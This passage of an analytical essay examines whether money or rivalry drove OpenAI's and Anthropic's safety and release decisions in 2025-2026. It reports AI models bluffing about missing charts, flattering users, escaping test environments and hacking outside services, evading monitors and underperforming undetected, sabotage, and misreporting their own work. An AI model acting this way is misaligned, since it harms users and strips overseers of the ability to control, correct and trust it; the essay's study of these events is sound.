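| Coding tasks designed to be impossible | 17.6% | 25.6% |
| Questions about a missing chart, flexible format | 34.1% | 54% |
| Questions about a missing chart, strict format | 34.3% | 88.8% |

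In the missing-chart tests, OpenAI removed the charts from questions about them and checked whether the model answered anyway. GPT-5.2 did so more often, which OpenAI blamed partly on prompts that demanded a strict format, such as a whole number and nothing else. The model tended to obey the format when it should have admitted that there was no chart. That can't be the whole explanation, because the rate also rose by 20 points when the format left room to decline. In some of the coding tasks, GPT-5.2 tried to write a missing program from scratch, which OpenAI considered "arguably benign" because the model was making an honest attempt.

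The rate in ordinary use, which matters most to users, fell by almost four fifths. But the other results show that the model was more likely to bluff in some situations where it couldn't do what it was asked. That would matter to a business that uses software to read thousands of documents automatically, especially if nobody checks each answer.

Simo told reporters that OpenAI was "improving on pretty much every dimension of safety". This was a fair description of the Thinking version, which improved in ten of the eleven categories of forbidden or sensitive content that OpenAI tested and kept a perfect score in the other. The Instant version improved in five categories and got worse in five, including hate and harassment, though some of the changes were tiny.

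Instant also became easier to *jailbreak*, or trick into producing content it should refuse. Its rate of unsafe answers on a set of difficult jailbreaks rose from 2.4 to 12.2 per cent. OpenAI found that its automated grader had made some mistakes, but it attributed the rest of the rise to a real decline in how the model handled some requests for illicit help, and said it would investigate this for future updates. OpenAI released the model after finding this fault but before fixing it, which is the clearest sign of haste in the system card.

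The fault was not alarming, however. Instant was still slightly harder to jailbreak than the version of GPT-5 OpenAI was running in October. Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tests whether models secretly work against their developers, judged GPT-5.2 unlikely to be capable of causing a catastrophe by doing so. In his review, *GPT-5.2 Is Frontier Only For The Frontier*, Mowshowitz found no major safety concerns. If launching earlier made the model less safe, the effect was too small for outsiders to see easily.

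### Testing and the GPT-4o update in April 2025

OpenAI's critics had better evidence from eight months earlier. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that the company had cut the time for safety testing from months to days (summarised in Chivers, 2025, *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate*). The newspaper spoke to eight OpenAI staff or outside testers, according to Jikguard's *OpenAI used to test its AI models for months* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reports that testers had six months with GPT-4 in 2023, but that some had less than a week by April 2025. One person testing OpenAI's o3 model said that there was more demand for the technology, so "they want it out faster".

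METR, an outside organisation that tests models for dangerous abilities, had three weeks to test o3. It warned that more thorough testing would probably reveal further abilities or risks. Swan adds in *Safety Versus Profits* that METR received an earlier version of the model than the one OpenAI released.

OpenAI replied that it still put safety first, and pointed to its automated tools and its testing of nearly final models, which it called "basically identical" to the released ones. Automation can shorten testing without weakening it, so less was lost than the drop from months to days suggests. But automated tests mostly look for problems that somebody has already thought of. Outside testers need time to find the others, and OpenAI didn't address that in its reply.

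An update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's standard model, soon showed how a developer can miss a problem that its tests don't cover. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later. The new version was *sycophantic*: it flattered users and agreed with them too readily, even when they were angry or about to do something rash.

Engineers had made many candidate versions of the update and tested the best few on a small share of users. Users preferred a version that staff called HH and were more likely to return to it each day. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH seemed wrong, but OpenAI released it anyway. This account comes from *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), an investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees.

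OpenAI admitted most of this within a week. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it called the launch "the wrong call" and explained that it had trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can reward flattery. Its launch process had no test for sycophancy, although Anthropic had developed one in 2022. OpenAI wrote that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, but three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the tone team had set up a chat channel to discuss it.

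After withdrawing HH, OpenAI went back to a version from March that Altman also considered too sycophantic. The company kept it because it was better at mathematics, science and coding than older versions. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT that year, three of whom died.

The GPT-4o update is a clear example of distortion as defined above, because OpenAI later judged the decision to be wrong. It's less clear that more time would have helped, because the company already had the warning it needed and gave more weight to data on how often users returned.

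OpenAI also wasn't obviously short of money that April. It had announced a record $40 billion funding round on 31 March, although most of the money had yet to arrive. Hurried testing in the weeks after that announcement would be odd if the main cause were fear of running out of cash. Google was also slow to publish safety information that spring, releasing its report on Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks after the model.

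OpenAI promised in May 2025 to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as possible reasons to block a launch. GPT-5.2 was an early test of that promise. The company now measured deception in several ways and published the bad results along with the good, which was an improvement. But it also launched the model with worse results on three of the six measures. That decision is defensible given how much deception fell in ordinary use, but it shows how much discretion OpenAI kept over whether to launch.

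### From a pause to closures in 2026

Some staff welcomed the code red. An employee who worked on ChatGPT and its coding products told Fortune, "We were starting to get distracted before", and described the mood inside the company as focused but not panicked. Calcalist reported that current and former employees later told the Wall Street Journal that OpenAI's "do-it-all" strategy had caused confusion.

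In March 2026, around the time Simo warned staff about side quests, OpenAI closed Sora, and Disney's planned $1 billion investment fell through. OpenAI had announced the Disney deal less than four months earlier, in the same week it released GPT-5.2. The deal would have brought the studio's characters to OpenAI's products.

OpenAI also shelved an "adult mode" that would have let ChatGPT hold erotic conversations. The Daily Perspective's *OpenAI shelves ChatGPT adult mode, pivoting away from consumer gambles* (2026), an AI-written summary of press reports, gives several reasons. OpenAI's advisers on users' wellbeing had unanimously opposed the plan. Its software for estimating users' ages mistook about 12 per cent of minors for adults. Investors thought the feature was a risky distraction from selling to businesses. Commercial pressure and safety concerns both favoured shelving the feature,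 which the usual argument for distortion doesn't predict.

The cuts suggest that the code red chose the wrong target. In December Altman put ChatGPT ahead of advertising and AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own. By March Simo was telling staff to concentrate on programmers and businesses, where Anthropic was winning with a coding agent. OpenAI had changed its main priority within four months. Its response to Gemini 3 resembles threat rigidity, since it concentrated on the product it already knew best.

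The comparison is only partly fair. Shopping agents were among the projects Altman paused, but OpenAI kept working on coding. GPT-5.2 was a strong coding model, and at its launch the company promised a version tuned for Codex, its coding agent, within weeks. In December, Fortune heard rumours of a more serious problem that was already several months old. Many of OpenAI's large pretraining runs in 2025 had reportedly produced no improvement over earlier models, and an eight-week push on ChatGPT could do little about that.

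Altman conceded much of this in August 2026. According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Reset* (2026), he told TIME, "We clearly had some missteps as a company," citing product direction and pretraining. By then OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $40 billion, well behind Anthropic's.

The December pause was mostly a way to focus, because it had an end date and staff could return to the paused projects in January. The closure of Sora was mostly a retreat, because OpenAI gave up a large investment and a product it had launched only the previous autumn. The closure may still have been right, since Sora did little for the customers OpenAI most needed. But OpenAI would have saved more by never launching Sora, and it did so when money was easier to raise. This gives some support to the view that plentiful money makes developers careless.

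### Rivals first, then money

A competitor's model set off the code red. Altman declared it two weeks after Gemini 3 came out, and his staff were reportedly worried about Google. A company doesn't have to be short of money to react this way. Google had plenty of cash when it declared its own code red in 2022 after ChatGPT appeared.

Altman's choice of what to postpone also suggests that running out of money was not his most urgent fear. OpenAI delayed advertising and online shopping, which were part of its plan to break even by 2030, and accepted less revenue in the short run to protect ChatGPT's popularity. A company that expected to run out of cash within months would have sped up those projects.

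Yet OpenAI needed that popularity to raise money. Goldman reported that OpenAI was counting on another $100 billion from investors. In *OpenAI races to release updated ChatGPT in response to Gemini*, Keegan suggested that Altman feared being unable to pay for the company's $1.4 trillion of computing commitments if ChatGPT became less popular. Visits to ChatGPT's website dropped in November, while Gemini's monthly users had grown from 450 million in July to 650 million.

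OpenAI had acted on the same fear before Gemini 3. In October, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" over what he called "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen". He told staff that the newer, safer version of the chatbot wasn't connecting with users. One of his goals was to raise daily users by 5 per cent before the end of the year.

A former OpenAI researcher told Fortune how losing to Google could hurt OpenAI financially. If Gemini were clearly better, developers would stop paying to build on OpenAI's models. Google might also give Gemini away, which could destroy OpenAI's subscription business. Google could afford this because its other businesses make so much money. OpenAI had no comparable income, so the competition put it at greater financial risk.

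Launching GPT-5.2 a little earlier added fairly little to OpenAI's direct earnings. If OpenAI made at most $110 million a week after computing costs, as estimated earlier, 20 days would have brought in no more than about $300 million, a tiny fraction of what it hoped to raise. Showing investors and customers that it could still match Google was probably worth much more. If OpenAI had already had enough cash to cover two years of spending, it would probably still have declared the code red, but it might have taken the extra weeks that some employees wanted.

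## Anthropic's safety pledge and release decisions in 2026

Anthropic's conduct in 2026 looked inconsistent. In February it dropped a promise to stop training models that it couldn't make safe. In April it kept its most capable model from the public, at some cost to its business. In September its chief executive called for AI development to slow down, and ten days later the company launched a new model. Anthropic had plenty of cash throughout, but its lead over its rivals varied, so its decisions help separate the effects of financial pressure from those of competitive pressure.

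### The old promise to pause

Anthropic became the first AI company to publish a safety framework when it released the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment for the research organisation GovAI, Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund count 11 companies that have since adopted similar frameworks.

The policy rested on conditional promises. For example, if a model became able to help someone with basic scientific training make a chemical or biological weapon, Anthropic had to have its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards in place.

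Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the last edition before the change, set out what the company would do if a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that weren't ready. It would first look for a quick substitute that gave the same assurance, such as blocking certain answers. If no substitute was good enough, it would withdraw the model from customers, or delete the model's *weights* (the numbers that training produces) if it couldn't protect them from theft. Anthropic also promised that if a new model in training proved as capable as the one it couldn't secure, "we will pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard".

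These promises were expensive. Anthropic expected security work alone to occupy 5 to 10 per cent of its employees, and a long pause would also have reduced its sales.

In a footnote, Anthropic said it "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of the danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards, since Anthropic's own models would then add little to the risk. The footnote made no exception for a shortage of money. If Anthropic did lower its safeguards, it would have to admit how large the overall risk was and press the US government to act.

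Anthropic had loosened the requirements before. In May 2025, the month it first put ASL-3 safeguards into effect, it decided that its security did not have to protect against theft by employees with access to the systems that handle the weights. It reasoned that few employees could steal a model, and that they had little effect on the dangers ASL-3 was meant to prevent.

### What replaced it

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company commits to keeping its ASL-3 safeguards. But it now lists security strong enough to stop a government's hackers only as a recommendation for the industry, and it writes of such recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

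Anthropic will now issue a Risk Report every three to six months, explaining how dangerous it thinks its models are and why it is going ahead with them. It will also publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals it calls "not hard commitments", and will publicly grade itself on them.

An appendix on competitors describes when Anthropic would still delay a model. It applies mostly to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defined in February as those that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018 to 2024 pace into one year.

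| Situation | What Anthropic promised |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor is close to one | To delay development and release until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
| Every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | To match or exceed their safety measures, and to delay until it can |
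| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make "a significant effort" to match it, without necessarily delaying |

Anthropic says it rewrote the policy because it might face a close race against a careless competitor, but it made no promise to delay in such a race. It wrote that this situation had not yet arisen but "looks likely enough that we want to prepare for it". Even when Anthropic is ahead, it promises to wait only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead", so a rival's progress could end a delay while the danger remained.

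These terms depend almost entirely on what competitors do. Cost matters only when Anthropic is deciding whether to copy a rival's safeguard. If an investor had given the company enough money in February to cover two years of spending, its obligations under the appendix would have been the same.

### Why Anthropic changed the policy

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that it didn't make sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". In the policy, Anthropic argues that if a careful developer stopped, the least careful ones would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor noted that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators. DeepMind belongs to one of the world's richest companies, so a developer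 doesn't have to be short of money to find this argument convincing.

Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons when it announced the new policy. It often couldn't tell from its tests whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results didn't prove that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available before the trials ended. Governments had also acted more slowly than Anthropic had hoped, and it thought some of the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve. It didn't complain about the expense of its existing safeguards, and said it had put ASL-3 in place "at reasonable costs".

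The timing also suggests that Anthropic was responding to rivals. It had announced a $30 billion fundraising less than two weeks earlier, so it had less reason to weaken its promises for lack of money. But the fundraising alone can't rule out a financial motive. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, said that many staff could see early discussions of something like the new policy in January 2025, when the company was far poorer.

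Anthropic's later actions are better evidence. It raised another $65 billion in May, but its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, repeats the argument about competitors almost word for word. Anthropic still declines to follow the industry-wide recommendations on its own. It had revised the policy four times since February, so it had several chances to restore the old promise if a shortage of money had been the reason for dropping it.

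In the February interview in which he complained of commercial pressure, Amodei also said, "The pressure to survive economically, while also keeping our values, is just incredible," as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI*. Even with $30 billion of new money, Anthropic depended on the rapid growth it had planned for. Amodei did not connect this financial pressure to the change in the safety policy.

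A less direct connection is that Anthropic fears losing its ability to do safety research if it pauses, and how quickly that happens depends partly on its finances. A developer with large reserves could keep paying its researchers through a six-month pause, while one that relied on the next funding round might lose its investors and then its staff. Kaplan also told TIME that Anthropic would probably "lose relevance as an innovator" if it stopped while others continued, which large reserves would not prevent.

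### Was it right to drop the promise?

Williams and Freund disliked the change at first, mainly because it made Anthropic more likely to release a model that posed unacceptable risks. They became more positive as they studied it. They had always doubted that Anthropic would pause, and a footnote in the old policy gave it a way to avoid pausing. The old policy also gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. They concluded that it was better to be honest about these limits than to retain a promise that Anthropic wouldn't honor.

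Williams and Freund still thought Anthropic could have promised more, such as a minimum level of staff or spending for its roadmap goals, or board approval before releasing models above a certain capability. They considered these steps relatively cheap. A company with $30 billion of new money could have afforded them, and neither would have forced it to pause while rivals went ahead, so Kaplan's reasoning doesn't explain why Anthropic left them out.

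Mowshowitz was harsher, arguing in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had broken promises people had relied on, even if it was right to abandon them. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, said Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the company, had once rebuked a critic for doubting that the conditions for a pause were clear. Thomas conceded that he and other employees had made the promises sound more ironclad than they should have.

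Mowshowitz also rejected the defence that the old footnote had always allowed this, arguing that it applied when a rival was reaching a dangerous threshold without proper safeguards, whereas Anthropic was now prepared to reach one first. He still credited the company for announcing the change before it had to act on it: "Officially breaking the commitments now is higher integrity than silently breaking them later."

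The two assessments differ mostly over how much the old promise was worth. Williams and Freund expected little from it, so they thought little had been lost. Mowshowitz gave more weight to people who had taken jobs at Anthropic, or stopped criticising it, partly because of what its staff had told them. He also expected other developers to now find it easier to break their own promises. The harm he describes is real even if Anthropic would never have paused, because governments and rivals have less reason to believe the next promise.

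Little of this supports the view that a lack of money distorted Anthropic's judgement, since the company kept the new policy after it became rich. The case against competition is stronger, because Anthropic says its rivals may stop it from meeting the standard it thinks would keep catastrophic risk low.

### Withholding Mythos

Two months later, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at breaking into computer systems, and declined to release it to the public, a decision that critics of the new policy might not have expected. Instead, it gave the model to selected organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing so that they could find and fix faults in their own software.

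In *Inside Anthropic, the $965 Billion AI Juggernaut* (2026), a Bloomberg programme, Amodei said that some of the first companies to try Mythos told Anthropic, "this is a super weapon, please don't release this". In a longer version of the interview, *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), he said that the model had found 271 new vulnerabilities in the Firefox web browser and thousands more inside private companies. He also said that withholding the model had hurt Anthropic commercially.

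The loss was probably smaller than it sounds, because that spring Anthropic already had more customers than its computing power could serve, and a popular new model would have needed the same chips. The shortage may even have made the decision easier, although Anthropic's stated reason was the danger to computer security.

According to Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT*, Amodei has described an earlier decision of this kind. He said Anthropic had a working version of Claude in 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT, but held it back for fear of starting an arms race. Once ChatGPT was out, he said, the arms race had begun and Anthropic could release its own model. He thought the delay had probably gained the world a few months but had clearly hurt his business.

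Anthropic was a small start-up in 2022 and one of the world's most valuable private companies in 2026, yet it held back a model in both years. In 2022, nobody had started the race it feared. In 2026, Amodei said in the same Bloomberg interview that Anthropic was "very far ahead right now on model quality". Both times, the company waited when it thought waiting wouldn't let a rival overtake it. This fits the policy's appendix and suggests that Anthropic's lead affected its caution more than its finances did. But these are only two cases, and the account of the first comes from Amodei himself.

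### The sceptical view of the Mythos decision

On 9 June Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model in the same class as Mythos, for general use. It added safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. Several critics thought the short wait made the original warning look like advertising.

Marcus, in *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, called the routine "scare, hype, release". He pointed out that Amodei and other future founders of Anthropic had put their names to OpenAI's 2019 announcement that GPT-2 was too dangerous to release in full. OpenAI released it later that year. Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower* also sympathized with people who treat Anthropic's warnings as marketing, but called Fable very impressive. Low (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos Warning Was Both Responsible*, considered the warning both responsible and clever marketing.

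Low's reading is the easiest to defend. Project Glasswing gave Anthropic publicity and close relationships with the organisations that joined. Amodei told Bloomberg that business customers care a great deal about trust, so a reputation for caution probably helps Anthropic sell its products. The Mythos decision is therefore weaker evidence of self-sacrifice than it would be if Anthropic's customers didn't care about safety.

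The pattern Marcus describes doesn't show whether Anthropic was sincere, because a sincere company would also warn people, give defenders time to repair their systems, build safeguards and then release the model. It is more useful to check whether the danger was real and whether anyone used the delay. The faults in Firefox suggest that defenders had something to repair. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but couldn't tell how much better Mythos was at finding them. So Anthropic had grounds for caution, though it may have overstated some of them.

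Anthropic may also have failed to follow its new policy. Version 3.0 required it to publish a discussion of certain models it was using internally, within 30 days of determining that they posed significant extra risks. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos*, a post on LessWrong, argues that the company did not meet this requirement. The post adds that giving an early version to a few outside customers might have counted as a public release, which would have required a discussion immediately. The 30-day rule is hard for outsiders to enforce because the 30 days start only when Anthropic itself decides that a model is risky enough. If the post is right, Anthropic broke one of its new promises within months, although it could have kept that promise by publishing a document, without giving up sales.

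### September: a call to slow down, then a launch

Amodei published an essay on 12 September calling for slower AI development. A week later, Reuters reported that Anthropic was considering releasing a new model before its public offering, to counter OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and was still evaluating the model's safety. Anthropic and OpenAI both launched models on 22 September.

Amodei's essay and the launch are consistent with the policy Anthropic had adopted in February. The company wanted all developers to slow down but refused to do so alone. But any developer can use this reasoning at any time, and as long as they all do, nobody slows down. OpenAI launched on the same day, so we can't tell whether Anthropic would have waited if its rival had been more cautious.

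If the model Anthropic launched was the one Reuters had described, only about three days passed between the report and the release. That doesn't prove Anthropic cut its testing short, because it may have begun its evaluation weeks earlier, and developers often test a model until shortly before they launch it.

Version 3.0 gave Anthropic's managers a lot of freedom over such decisions. When the company released a model it considered significantly more capable than those in its latest Risk Report, it had to publish an account of how the new model changed the risks, but the policy set no minimum period for testing. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision. The board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust also had to approve the Risk Report if Anthropic's case for going ahead depended heavily on comparing its risks with those of its rivals. As chief executive,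 Amodei had to prepare the company for its public offering and was also one of the two people who decided whether its models were safe enough to launch.

Money gave Anthropic a clearer additional motive in this decision than in the year's other two, because a strong model in September would help persuade investors to buy its shares in November. But the company already had about twice the money it needed for the commitments due within a year, and it still launched on the same day as its main rival. Fear of running out of money probably didn't influence the date, though a wish to sell shares at a good price may have.

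### METR's review of Anthropic's safety work

On 20 October METR published an outside review of part of Anthropic's Risk Report. It examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from *misalignment* (models pursuing aims their developer didn't intend) was low. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right. It thought so mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do such harm, and less because of the company's safeguards or training.

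METR called the Risk Report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Some examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led METR to think that the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Anthropic had foreseen part of this problem in Version 3.0, where it wrote that an early argument for a model's safety might "rely heavily on capability limitations", and that it would need better evidence as the risk became harder to rule out. Limited capability is a poor long-term argument for safety when a company spends most of its money making its models more capable. According to METR, Anthropic did not yet have enough of the other evidence it would need.

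The review also shows some benefit from the new policy. Williams and Freund had worried that Anthropic would be evaluating its own work, since the policy required outside review of a Risk Report only when the report covered a highly capable model and omitted important information. METR's criticism was much more specific than anything outsiders could have written from the public version of the report alone.

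METR did not identify financial pressure as a cause of these weaknesses. Its review covered the summer of 2026, when Anthropic had ample cash, so a lack of money is an unlikely explanation for poor monitoring. A lack of time is more plausible. Chris Painter of METR had said in February that methods for assessing and reducing risk were not keeping up with the models. Money can pay for more researchers and tests, but a company that releases a new model every few months may still not give the researchers time to finish their work.

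## OpenAI's releases as its funding tightened in late 2026

OpenAI is a better case than Anthropic for studying how a shortage of money affects a frontier developer, because Anthropic had plenty throughout 2026. By the autumn, OpenAI was spending far more than it had planned, and investors were slow to cover the difference. In the same months, it delayed one model over safety concerns, abandoned another and released a third that early users complained about.

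### How short of money was OpenAI?

OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion in 2026, about 80 per cent more than it had forecast, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026), published on 1 December. That implies an earlier forecast of about $25 billion. 虎嗅网's *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026) (roughly, "OpenAI is trapped in growth") reports that OpenAI has raised its revenue forecast by only about $5 billion. Since it expects to spend that extra revenue as well as burn about $20 billion more cash, its spending is some $25 billion above plan. The company is paying for a chip of its own design and for consumer hardware, as well as for training and running models.

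OpenAI used $3.7 billion in cash in the first quarter, which leaves about $41 billion of its expected $45 billion burn for the other nine months, or $4.6 billion a month. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*, reports a third-quarter operating loss of about $13.5 billion on revenue of $10 billion. The loss includes stock-based pay, which uses no cash.

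Investors put $122 billion into OpenAI in March, at a valuation of $852 billion. In September it asked for another $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion or more. By 22 October it had lowered that to $1.25 trillion because some investors objected to the price, according to Dina (2026), in *OpenAI funding round valuation cut to $1.25tn as UAE and Coatue lead*. At the end of October it cut the target to $20 billion, of which it had secured about $11 billion, *OpenAI Cut Its Funding Round Target to Up to $20 Billion* (2026) reports. A month later it was still looking for the rest. A financial adviser described "lots of arm twisting" with existing investors, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk*.

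Reports differ on whether the $1.25 trillion valuation includes the new money, but for a $20 billion round the difference is less than 2 per cent.

At $45 billion a year, OpenAI burns $3.75 billion a month, so $20 billion would last a little over five months. At the faster rate since April, it would last about four and a half months, and the $11 billion already secured would last less than three.

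Those figures show how little the round would add, but not how long OpenAI could survive. The company expects to burn another $40 billion in 2027. If all of March's $122 billion arrived, it would cover 2026 and 2027 and leave $37 billion. Investors often pay for such large rounds in instalments, so OpenAI may not have had all of it. The more serious problem was the longer-term shortfall, since in July OpenAI presented a forecast that from 2026 through 2030 it would use $278 billion more cash than it took in. It was therefore under financial pressure, but not about to run out of cash.

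OpenAI could also probably have raised more money by accepting a lower valuation than it wanted. Even $1.25 trillion was 47 per cent above its March valuation. But Pejic (2026), in *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race*, argues that going public at a poor valuation would leave OpenAI with comparatively little cash and weaken its case to investors.

OpenAI's compute commitments came to about $750 billion in late 2026. That was roughly half of the $1.4 trillion it had announced a year earlier, but more than the $600 billion it told investors in February it aimed to spend on computing by 2030. The $600 billion figure may be lower because some contracts run past 2030. A $20 billion funding round would cover less than 3 per cent of the commitments. Doubts about OpenAI's finances had also begun to affect its suppliers. Oracle has borrowed heavily to build data centres under a contract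 with OpenAI worth about $300 billion, and by 4 December the cost of insuring Oracle's debt against default had reached a record.

### The $20 billion that disappeared from OpenAI's revenue

According to Landymore, OpenAI told investors in September that its annualised revenue was $50 billion, nearly $20 billion less than the figure it had given them a month before. The press reported the correction in early October. The higher figure is close to the $70 billion OpenAI hoped to reach by the end of the year, so it may have been partly a forecast. Investors were still complaining about the company's opaque accounts in December.

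The $50 billion figure fits the other numbers. Third-quarter revenue of $10 billion averages out to $40 billion a year, and because revenue grew by nearly half from the previous quarter, the annual rate would have been well above that average by the end of the quarter. The figure also fits the full-year forecast of $35 billion. OpenAI took in about $5.7 billion in the first quarter, and the third quarter's growth rate implies about $6.8 billion in the second. Subtracting those amounts and the third quarter's $10 billion from the forecast leaves about $12.5 billion for the fourth quarter, or $50 billion a year.

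OpenAI's annualised revenue was still about $50 billion at the end of November. It forecasts $105 billion for 2027, and to meet that forecast its monthly revenue would have to average about twice the November level.

A public offering would have been the obvious way for OpenAI to raise a large sum. The company filed confidentially for one in June, and Sarah Friar told staff in August that it would be public in 2027. In September, before investors had pushed the valuation down, Altman said that "right now would be an ill-advised moment to go public." OpenAI now plans to list in the first half of 2027 and has presented the private round as an "opportunistic" bridge to that date. That description became less convincing as the round shrank. In November Anthropic raised more than $100 billion from its own offering and gave investors audited accounts to compare with OpenAI's.

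### The safety delays of August and September

OpenAI's unusual caution in the summer followed an accident. In July its models broke out of a controlled test and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). On 7 August OpenAI announced that a different model, Astra, might have "critical" hacking abilities. Under OpenAI's safety framework, this meant slowing Astra's development until it had the right safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* noted that this could be the first time a frontier developer had slowed one of its models for such a reason.

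On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that the company had stopped *reinforcement learning* for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and earns rewards for success. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold. The company said that securing its research systems had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research". According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, new automated monitors also needed about a fifth as much computing as the work they watched, and OpenAI said it would not pass this cost on to customers.

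Anthropic, the richer company, didn't pause. Days earlier, it had said that its safeguards made a pause on its most capable models unnecessary. If a shortage of money were the main reason that developers neglect safety, we would expect OpenAI to have been the one to carry on. But OpenAI also had more reason to pause because its accident was worse. Its models had escaped from their test environment, while Anthropic's had gained unauthorised access to outside systems after someone accidentally left them connected to the internet.

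OpenAI had also recently lost its head of safety systems and several other people who had led safety or ethics work. In Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, called the pause a legitimate effort and argued that more researchers would have left without it. The risk of losing staff is a competitive pressure, and here it favoured caution.

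The delay was fairly short. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after its first warning. Only two days before the release, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* had confirmed that the model could find unknown security flaws and develop exploits for them without a person guiding each step.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports mixed safety results for GPT-6 Astra. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It was also harder to trick into harmful answers. But it was better at controlling the written reasoning that OpenAI's monitors read. When OpenAI instructed it to evade those monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test undetected, and it sometimes completed sabotage tasks too. OpenAI published these findings and released the model anyway, pointing out that Astra broke safety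 rules less often than Sol overall. Outsiders can't easily tell whether another month before release would have made the model easier to monitor.

GPT-6 Astra sold so well that OpenAI ran short of computing power. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that by 11 September the company had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month plan. OpenAI was turning away its best-paying individual customers while trying to raise $30 billion. More cash would not have got OpenAI more chips that month, so this was the same kind of shortage that had held Anthropic back in the spring.

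A second pause began on 20 September. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after one escaped a restricted environment and reached the internet, according to SnipVote's *OpenAI pauses training of its 'most capable models'* (2026), an AI-written summary of a Verge report. An agent had used a gap in the restrictions to reach public chatbot services and exposed users' images. Other agents had entered government websites without permission. OpenAI still launched two other models that week, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, in the same-day contest with Anthropic described above.

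### Why OpenAI abandoned GPT-6.1

On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the newspaper that it was less honest about what it had and hadn't done, and more likely to press on with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe (Zeff, 2026, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*). OpenAI confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

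OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025 even though it also did worse than its predecessor on several tests of deception. OpenAI therefore applied a stricter standard in September 2026, when it was burning cash much faster, which is the opposite of what we would expect if financial pressure distorted its decisions.

OpenAI made the two decisions under different conditions, though. A deceptive model does more damage when it works alone for hours and can break into computer systems, so OpenAI had a stronger reason to refuse to release GPT-6.1. Refusing was also easier than it would have been in December, because GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old and selling well, whereas GPT-5.1 had fallen behind Google's model within days of its release.

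On the same day, OpenAI proposed in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to document the safety of a frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. This would move the check from just before release to during training, when a developer has spent less on the model and has less to lose by stopping.

### The order of events

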